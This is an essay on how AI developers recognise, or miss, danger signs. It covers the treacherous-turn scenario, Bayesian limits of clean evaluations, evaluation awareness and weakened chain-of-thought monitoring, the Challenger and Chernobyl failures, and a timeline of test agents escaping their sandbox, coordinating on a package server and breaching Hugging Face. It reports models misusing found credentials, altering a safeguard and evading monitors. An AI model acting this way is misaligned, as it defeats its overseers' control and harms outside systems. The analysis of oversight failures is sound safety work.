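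Soares admits he offers little defence of the comparison between noticing facts and taking advantage of them. A person can know that shoplifting would be easy and never do it, and a model might be the same. His argument is also less worrying for a model whose weights stay fixed after release, because the developer can test each new version. It matters more for agents that work for days, since they can gather facts and combine them in ways no short test covered.

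### The treacherous turn

The most troubling explanation for a clean record is that the system behaves well because this is how it gets out of the test. Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, describes how this could happen:

1. Early AI systems, such as driverless lorries, cause occasional accidents through poor judgement. Smarter versions cause fewer, so people learn that smarter AI is safer.
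2. Researchers build a much more general system and test it in a sealed environment. Its goals differ from theirs, but it is not yet strong enough to resist them.
3. The system understands that the researchers will shut it down or change it if it misbehaves, so it cooperates. It does this more convincingly as it becomes more capable.
4. The excellent results persuade the researchers to let it out. By now, people who warned about earlier systems have been wrong many times, and large industries depend on the technology.
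5. When the system is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it starts to pursue its own goals, without warning.

*Treacherous Turn*, an article on the forum LessWrong, notes that a weak agent may cooperate only because it gains more from trading with others than it could take by force. That might no longer be true if the agent became more capable, and it could then stop cooperating without hating anyone.

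The turn also doesn't require a plan from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to be useful and pleasant, and it gets better at both. Eventually it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Tests before then would find no deception because there was none, so this version is very close to Soares's point.

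In the version that involves deception, the system must care about goals beyond the current task, recognise tests reliably, behave well in all of them, and judge correctly when it has become too strong to stop. Today's models may fail some of these conditions, but if a future system met them all, good behaviour would no longer distinguish it from a safe one. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes Bostrom's point that friendly and unfriendly AIs alike have reason to behave nicely "while in the box".

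### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a developer should learn from a good result. Let D mean that the model is dangerous. Then:

P(D | pass) = P(pass | D) P(D) / [P(pass | D) P(D) + P(pass | safe) P(safe)]

Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is 10 per cent before the test, and 95 per cent of safe models pass. If 80 per cent of dangerous models also pass, a pass lowers the probability of danger only to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.855), or 8.6 per cent, so the developer has learned almost nothing. If only 5 per cent of dangerous models pass, a pass lowers it to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.855), or 0.6 per cent.

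| Dangerous models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

Even the test that 80 per cent of dangerous models pass is worth running, because a fail triples the estimated probability that a model is dangerous. A fail is much stronger evidence of danger than a pass is of safety. If dangerous models behaved carefully enough to pass every time, a pass would slightly raise the estimate, to 10.5 per cent.

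Repeating a weak test helps only if the results are independent. If a dangerous model has an 80 per cent chance of passing each time, ten independent passes lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2 per cent. But if 80 per cent of dangerous models recognise the test and always pass, while the rest always fail, the first pass lowers that chance only to 8.6 per cent. The next nine passes don't change it if safe models also get the same result every time.

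### Whether models know that they are in a test

Developers do not know what share of dangerous models would pass, but they can look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. They usually search the model's chain of thought for remarks to that effect. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra made them in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo also had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

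Awareness was much less common in the simulation based on staff members' coding tasks, at 9.6 per cent for Astra and 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 0.76 per cent in the original records of real work. OpenAI also checked the simulation's realism by having GPT-5.6 Sol pick the real record out of a pair. It wrongly picked Astra's simulated record 42.6 per cent of the time, not far from the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

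Astra got 53 per cent fewer ratings of 3 than GPT-5.6 Sol in the full set of cases, and about 57 per cent fewer when OpenAI left out those in which either model mentioned a test. The gap should have shrunk if Astra had behaved better only because it recognised the simulation. That it didn't shrink is fairly good evidence that the improvement is real, as long as models usually mention a test when they recognise one.

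AI developers don't always recognise the danger of what they have built in time. In 2025 Anthropic was already investigating evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, for the system card of Claude Opus 4.5. In its 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that rates of evaluation awareness in that model and in Opus 4.8 were significant, and that the awareness was "not always verbalized". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that the company found more written awareness in Opus 4.8 than in other recent models, although one of its tests showed the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimated the model's evaluation awareness. It also points out that most of the models Anthropic used as evaluators came from the same family as Opus 4.8, so they may share its assumptions. It concludes that Anthropic's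 methods don't justify so much confidence, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking exercise, Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes noticed inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence about what it would do on the internet. That would be only limited reassurance, because models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

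### When the chain of thought is harder to read

All these measurements depend on models writing down what they are thinking. In mid-2025, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers helped write a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes an expert who said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the attack on Hugging Face.

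OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought. Astra is less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its chain of thought contains. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, including when they told it to do badly on a test on purpose.

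In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also says that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

OpenAI does not know why Astra has more control over its chain of thought, but it is quite confident that the new architecture is not responsible. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong commentator doubts that the architecture had so little to do with the loss of monitorability. Several of the experts who spoke to Fortune were more worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further.

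An unreliable monitor weakens the statistical evidence too. If it catches a fraction *r* of failures, *n* tests with no alarms give an upper limit of about 3/(*rn*) for the failure rate. OpenAI's monitor judged the 54,218 simulated coding tasks by reading the model's chain of thought. The limit is 1 in 18,000 if the monitor would catch every level 4 action, 1 in 9,000 if it would catch half, and 1 in 1,800 if it would catch a tenth. OpenAI had tried the monitor on synthetic examples of level 4 behaviour, but actions by a model that wrote down less of its reasoning might be harder to catch than those examples.

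### The case that present models are easy to catch

Developers can reply that their tests keep finding faults. In the hacking test with planted targets, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the targets in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum effort. In Apollo's task, it falsified data in 36 per cent of runs. If a model misbehaves in 36 per cent of runs, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that ten independent runs will all look clean. For faults this frequent, even a modest test belongs in the top row of the Bayes table, where a pass is very reassuring.

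Testers catch Astra misbehaving too, though less often. While investigating duplicate notifications for a user in OpenAI's simulation, it found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without permission. In another case, it changed a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In AISI's exercise, Astra usually asked the user for permission to do certain things, which would be surprising in a system that was hiding its intentions. AISI also found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being told to.

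OpenAI built several of its tests after Astra had finished training, so the model could not simply have learned the right answers. In one, a second AI model had just refused, on safety grounds, to let the model being tested take an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In another, Astra looked for a way past a restriction in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model carefully hiding its dispositions would presumably have failed less often, unless it thought the failures too minor to matter.

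The reply is convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol and fairly convincing for Astra. It is weaker for later models, because overeager agents are the easiest kind to catch. Developers can train that fault away, which would leave the faults that their tests do not detect. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, visible misbehaviour decreased, awareness of tests increased and the chain of thought became less informative. Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem would look like this in its early stages, but a real improvement in alignment would look the same if the model had also become more perceptive. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to make clear that an absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

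More clean results of the same kind cannot show whether a model is safe or the tests are missing a danger, because either would produce clean results. A developer needs to know how often a dangerous model would pass. It can estimate this by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors who do not know about the fault can find it.

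## Organisations that held a warning and did not act on it

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Three months later a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Engineers had described a serious design fault in writing years before each accident. The accidents therefore bear on the argument's third premise, that an organisation can hold a warning and not act on it. Both are famous because they ended badly, so they can show how an organisation fails to act on a warning but not how often this happens.

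### Challenger

The shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol made for NASA. Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep burning gas from escaping. The second ring was a backup.

Thiokol's engineers expected the pressure of ignition to squeeze the joint tighter. In 1977 they tested this by filling a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint opened instead. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol did not believe this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that October that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent in January 1978 and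 January 1979. The first called a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

In 1980 NASA classed the joint between segments of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters as having a working backup, although it acknowledged in the same entry of its critical parts list that nobody knew whether the second O-ring would seal if the first failed late in ignition. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted in 1982 that it would not and changed the classification, but the shuttle kept flying with the same joint.

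Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters, but after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that it had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not enter it in its system for tracking problems.

In 1985 a shuttle booster came back with a damaged backup O-ring, which meant the ring in front of it had failed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him who approved Challenger's flight knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers, although Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that everyone had known about the problem. The commission found no mention of the rings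 in several inches of paperwork certifying that the shuttle was ready.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall to 18 °F (−8 °C) overnight. They feared that cold rings would not seal, and the company told Marshall in a telephone conference that the launch should wait. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood this as a call for delay and suggested alerting more senior officials. His manager, Stanley Reinartz, heard only that Thiokol was raising some questions. Reinartz later confirmed to the commission that he had made the decision not to take the matter higher.

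Thiokol then recommended in writing that NASA should not launch below 53 °F (12 °C). Later that night its managers reversed the recommendation, while its engineers continued to object. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, confirms that both company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

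Of the five stages of recognition, signal and notice went well, because the 1977 test revealed the fault and engineers saw it at once. Interpretation failed outside Ray's office because Thiokol's managers and Marshall's project managers believed there was ample margin. Escalation failed over several years of reviews and again on the night before the accident. The recognition lag lasted more than eight years and ended only with the accident.

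### Two estimates of the same risk

The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

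The shuttle programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more shuttles in that many flights was 39 per cent by the engineers' figure and less than one in a million by the managers'.

The managers could not have got their figure from the shuttle's record, which was 24 flights without a loss when Challenger took off. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, 24 flights in a row would succeed 79 per cent of the time, so the record fitted their estimate almost as well as it fitted the managers'. By the 3/*n* rule, the record could rule out only risks above about 12 per cent per flight.

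The history of other rockets was a better source for estimating the risk. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and that great care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

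Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. Engineers at the company that built the shuttle's main engines, which were separate from the boosters, put the risk of engine failure at 1 in 10,000. The engineers at Marshall who oversaw the work put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. The company's engineers knew the engines best, and their estimate of the risk was some thirty times lower than Marshall's. They may have been right, since the main engines caused neither of the two shuttle losses. But a developer that claims to be the best judge of its own system would need to explain why being close to the work improves its judgement more than it biases it.

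### How an anomaly becomes normal

In her 1996 study of the decision to launch Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called what had happened in the years before it the normalisation of deviance. A part behaves in a way its design does not allow. The engineers analyse the problem and conclude that it is tolerable this once, and the flight returns safely. At the next review they compare new damage with the damage earlier flights survived, rather than with the design, which allowed none. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or hiding anything.

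A simple version of the process is a review board that accepts any damage up to a limit *L*, and updates the limit after every safe flight:

new *L* = the larger of the old *L* and the damage on this flight

This limit can rise but never fall. It is also unrelated to the amount of damage that would destroy the ring, so the board could come very close to that amount without any change in its meetings.

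The board at NASA had a bad argument about where that point was. On one flight, gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only after engineers cut it a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through when the first ordinary load crosses it. The designers meant the beam not to crack at all, so there is no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood why the burning was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could say that it would not be three times as deep on the next one.

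He found the same drift in the rules for the blades of a pump in the main engines:

1. NASA began with a rule from civil aviation. Two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the engine it wanted to certify, and a cracked blade counted as a failure.
2. Blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Halving this would have given a limit of about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375.
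3. It justified this with one pump that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.
4. Officials then argued that only a blade that broke completely should count as a failure. By that definition, no engine had failed.

Later experiments produced cracks after as little as 1,150 seconds. Each change to the standards had an argument behind it, and Feynman conceded that the last one might even be correct. But every change loosened the standards, and he thought this was because engineers could not work fast enough to meet both the original standards and the launch schedule.

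Engineers, like managers, can come to accept an anomaly. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol, one of the strongest opponents of the launch, told the commission that tests had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly with damaged rings in conditions like those of earlier flights. He objected that night because the cold was outside that experience. In an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, Feynman described the history as "warning after warning after warning", but each warning had come from a flight that the people at the reviews had also seen succeed.

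One group at NASA avoided the drift. One team wrote the shuttle's flight software, and a separate team tested it as a suspicious customer would. NASA treated any error the second team found as seriously as if it had happened in flight, and traced its origin. The team had found only about six such errors. Feynman saw no sign that the software group was lowering its standards, although managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because they so rarely found anything.

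NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger but continued to tolerate recurring faults. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam broke off and damaged a wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had grown used to treating it as a maintenance problem.

### Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, lowering the control rods into the reactor could briefly speed up the chain reaction, although the rods absorb neutrons and should slow it. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains why and includes the findings of a Soviet commission.

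The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water ran through tubes in a core 7 metres high. The water carried away heat and absorbed some neutrons. Below the absorbing part of each control rod hung a length of graphite, to keep water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. In an emergency shutdown, the descending graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, so the reaction there could accelerate until the absorbing part arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

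The effect was most dangerous when many rods were fully raised. Another design weakness added to the danger. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, so when more water boiled, the reaction sped up and boiled still more.

On 26 April 1986 the staff were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps going as it slowed down. They had trouble controlling the reactor and ran the test at much lower power than planned, with nearly all the rods raised. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later alarms went off because the power was rising too fast, and six seconds after that an instrument indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The IAEA's advisers do not know for certain what started the surge, but they think the descending rods were probably decisive.

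In late 1983, Soviet specialists starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania discovered that an emergency shutdown could boost the reaction. They also saw this effect during the startup of the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. That December, the institute in charge of the science described the effect in writing and added that a more thorough analysis would probably find other dangerous situations. The specialists proposed redesigning the control rods and, until then, limiting how many the operators could raise completely.

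In 1984 the chief designer told the other plants with such reactors that he intended to impose a limit, but he never did. According to the IAEA, many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". The limit might not have been enough, because the Soviet commission found that, as drafted, it still allowed the reaction at the bottom of the core to speed up when all the rods moved together.

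The operators broke a rule that at least the equivalent of 15 rods had to remain in the core. A calculation after the accident put the figure at 8. The computer that worked out this figure was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do it. The operators' instructions presented the rule as a way of keeping the power evenly spread, and nobody had explained that the shutdown system depended on it. The IAEA's advisers still blame the operators for changing the test as they went along, but not for expecting the shutdown button to shut the reactor down.

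After a 1975 accident near Leningrad at a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's, experts recommended a faster shutdown system. Officials blamed the accident on a manufacturing defect, and the people who ran the other plants did not learn the real causes. In August 1986, Soviet experts told the IAEA that the Chernobyl operators had caused the disaster by violating procedures. They did not acknowledge the fault in the control rods until the following year.

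At Chernobyl, as at NASA, there was a warning signal and people noticed it. Interpretation partly succeeded, because the designers knew about the effect but never calculated how bad it could be. The Soviet commission suspected that the designers did not realise the effect could end in disaster. If so, the recognition lag lasted almost two and a half years. If they did realise, the lag was over by 1984 and they failed to act on what they knew.

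Challenger's engineers needed to warn officials above them who could cancel the launch. At Chernobyl, the people at the top knew of the danger and needed to warn the night shift below them. An AI developer could fail as Chernobyl's management did if its safety researchers told the chief executive that a model habitually used stolen passwords but did not tell the engineers who decide which servers it runs on.

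### Smoke in the waiting room

People can ignore a warning even when they have no managers to persuade. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75 per cent) reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors told to ignore it, and only one of the ten reported it. The groups were small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

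Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as people were when alone, the chance that all three would fail to report it was 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1.6 per cent. Nobody reported it in five of the eight groups. The students did not act independently, because each watched the others to see whether there was anything to worry about, and the others were trying to look calm. Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it was not a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

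Yudkowsky based a 2017 essay on this experiment. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway because everybody knows that everybody else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for reacting. He predicted that there would never be such an alarm for AGI. There would be warning signs, but people could always explain them away, and no sign short of a working AGI would make it generally acceptable to act.

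He gave several reasons. The first impressive things computers do tend to be those that turn out easier than people thought, so after each achievement critics can say that the task never needed much intelligence. Inventors often cannot tell how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. AI researchers always find their work hard, because companies pay them to do what is only just possible. If they judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels, AGI will seem equally far away until they build it.

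Yudkowsky thought many confident statements that AGI was distant did not come from a real forecast. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed it was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. He got two hesitant answers after a silence. He also cited a survey in which researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. The 50 per cent estimate rose to 121 years when the question was about automating every occupation.

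The essay's argument would have worked just as well in 1970, which is a weakness. If no sign can show that AGI is near, the absence of an agreed sign is no reason to think that it is. Yudkowsky accepted that he could not say when AGI would arrive, but argued that people who plan to start safety work once the signs are clear will probably never start. That is persuasive to anyone who thinks the work is useful now, but it does not show how much of it is worth doing.

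The comparison with fire alarms also suggests an answer to Yudkowsky. People respond to alarms partly because schools and employers have drilled them to, and somebody had to invent the alarm and decide how much smoke should set it off. AI developers can do the same by agreeing in advance that a certain test result will trigger certain precautions. OpenAI's safety framework did this for hacking, so the company could restrict Astra without waiting for anyone to agree that the model was AGI. This is an exception to Yudkowsky's prediction, but a narrow one, because the framework covered a danger the company had defined beforehand and bound only that company.

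Yudkowsky has been right about AGI itself so far, since people could not agree whether Astra was AGI. He was less successful at predicting the mood, as he expected the heads of leading laboratories to go on publishing articles about the folly of worrying even when AGI was very near. By September 2026 several of them were calling for a slowdown, and nobody in the industry needed to fear looking foolish for being alarmed. But people who hear a fire alarm also know to leave, whereas the executives had not agreed who should stop what, or on what signal.

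### What is different at an AI developer

The pressure to carry on is probably stronger at an AI developer than it was at NASA or Chernobyl. NASA had a launch schedule to keep, and Feynman suspected that its managers exaggerated the shuttle's safety partly to protect its funding. At Soviet power stations, bonuses and penalties encouraged staff to put electricity production ahead of safety. But NASA could have grounded the shuttle for a year without losing customers to another company. If an AI developer withdraws its best model for a year, its rivals will release several better ones.

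New models also arrive so quickly that warnings can go out of date before anyone deals with them. The O-ring problem stayed the same for eight years, so anybody who read Ray's memo in 1985 would have learned something true about the next flight. An engineer who reports a worrying behaviour in an AI model may be told that its successor is already in training. This answer is hard to dispute because the successor sometimes won't have the problem. If it does, someone has to report it again, starting at the bottom of the organisation.

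Normalisation of deviance depends on repeated anomalies that do no harm, and AI agents produce many of them. Suppose that a developer's agents exceed their permissions twenty times in a month, mostly to finish an assigned task, and cause no damage. Staff will sensibly give the behaviour a name, such as "overeagerness", and a standard response. The twenty-first case then goes into the same category, even if the agent has done something much more serious. The name may be accurate, as it seems to be for most of what OpenAI saw in Astra, but it becomes dangerous when staff stop asking whether each new case fits it.

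In other ways an AI developer is better placed. The people who design a model, test it and run it internally often work for the same company, whereas the Soviet designers and operators belonged to separate organisations that barely communicated. Software is also easier to test repeatedly than a rocket. A developer could also copy NASA's software group by paying a separate team to prove that a model is not ready.

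AI developers differ most from these organisations in that many of their people expect danger. The RBMK's designers kept insisting it was extremely safe, and NASA's managers put the risk a thousand times lower than their engineers did. Thiokol's engineers argued their case on a private telephone line. By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist has voiced his worries publicly, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have taken their concerns to journalists. A manager who already believes that models can be dangerous should need less persuading that a particular model is.

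A general belief that AI is dangerous helps developers most when they are interpreting a warning. It helps less with noticing or escalating one, because people can hold that belief without knowing which line of a log to read or whom to call about it. OpenAI researchers warned in mid-2025 that monitoring was fragile, but a year later the company missed alerts about its agents before they broke into Hugging Face.

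## What OpenAI knew, and when, before its agents breached Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI did not realise that the attackers were its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August includes a table of events timed to the minute, which lets readers follow much of what its staff knew on each date. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They carried out the inquiry for METR with help from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The inquiry's terms excluded OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for what its staff saw and decided.

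### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to reach a secret string of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack at their best, so it removed the safeguards it puts on its products and let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. These are good ways to draw out a model's full ability, but they also meant OpenAI was running the models in their most dangerous form.

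OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents could download the ordinary software packages they needed from an internal server, and they all used the same login for it.

The attack involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Only a few staff used the research model, and the company never intended to release it. According to Wijk et al., it accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack.

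Persistence mattered because some of the tasks may be impossible, and an agent that will not give up on an impossible task tends to start looking for a way to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

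### From the first traces to the July outage

On 20 April an agent saved a file on the package server, which was there only to supply software. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not open some online documents that its task required, so it tried and failed to reach the internet through the server. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, until the server became a message board. On 13 May an agent looking for the same file searched Hugging Face with somebody else's credentials, which it had found exposed on the public internet.

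These events left traces in the logs, but OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed them at the time. Nobody would have learned much from a single stray file. The escape attempt on 8 May was a much better clue, because the agent was deliberately trying to do what the sandbox was meant to prevent.

By 26 May agents had reached the open internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, about two weeks after the first message on the board, an internal team saw an agent using it and saw agents going online without permission. OpenAI has not published how the team interpreted this or whom it told. Agents continued to use both the board and the internet for another month.

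On 26 June agents gave themselves administrator rights over the package server. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run, in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Detection had worked again, and the responders had most of the facts they needed. But they misinterpreted those facts and judged that a test in which agents were doing this could safely continue. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision. One plausible explanation is that activity in a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking. The message board had also done no visible harm in the six weeks since it began, and organisations come to treat an anomaly as normal when it continues without visible harm. OpenAI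 also hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff had rightly dismissed, so outsiders can't tell whether the responders were careless or made a judgement that is usually correct.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. On 5 July responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator rights and taken it over. The agents had held those rights for nine days by then, and OpenAI found out only because the server crashed. The responders took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version with tighter rules. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

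The responders acted quickly, but the incident leaders did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. An internal team had seen the board in May, and other responders had found it on 27 June. This information did not reach the leaders, much as NASA officials approved Challenger's launch without knowing that engineers had objected. OpenAI's leaders therefore dealt with a software flaw, when the larger problem was that agents were working together to get out.

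Rebuilding the server wiped the messages and closed the flaw, but it did not change the research model, which had been in training during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had restricted the agents' access without changing their dispositions, and the agents were capable enough to restore that access themselves.

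### The breach and the lags

The agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. That afternoon they ran their own commands on one of the machines. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

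Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as one of its customers, to find out whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, which agents were now attacking too. Staff began to stop the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI now understood what had happened and made the incident public on 21 July.

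| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to get out of its sandbox, 8 May | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | 72 |
| Staff see the messaging and the internet access, about 26 May | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | 54 |
| Staff investigate an alert and let the run continue, 27 June | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | 22 |
| Staff find that agents have taken over the server, 5 July | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | 14 |
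| The breach of Hugging Face begins, 11 July | OpenAI connects it to its agents, 20 July | 9 |

The recognition lag was at least 72 days, counted from the attempt on 8 May. Counting from 26 May, which gives 54 days, is a fairer way to judge how OpenAI's staff performed, because some of them had seen the behaviour themselves by then.

Both figures are short compared with the eight years at NASA or the two and a half at Chernobyl. But 54 days is about a hundred times as long as the agents took to get from one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator-level access across several groups of them. A company that takes weeks to recognise this kind of danger is unlikely to catch an attack in progress, so it has to recognise the danger before an attack starts.

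Sabin (2026) concluded in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further. An earlier response would probably have prevented the breach if it had stopped the evaluations. But OpenAI did respond on 5 July, six days before the breach, and the agents were back on the internet within three days.

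### The alarms that were not running

OpenAI checked afterwards whether the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught the attack. Those products have classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests and instructions for the model to stay within bounds. Customers can also turn on a reviewer, a second AI model that checks risky actions before the agent takes them. For the evaluation, OpenAI had either switched off or never used each of these safeguards.

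OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. In a new test, OpenAI found that agents with the commercial harness and instructions could be more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

The classifiers would also have flagged the agents' work, but this is weaker evidence that the classifiers would have helped. ExploitGym's tasks consist of hacking, so a classifier that flags hacking would probably flag an honest attempt at a task too.

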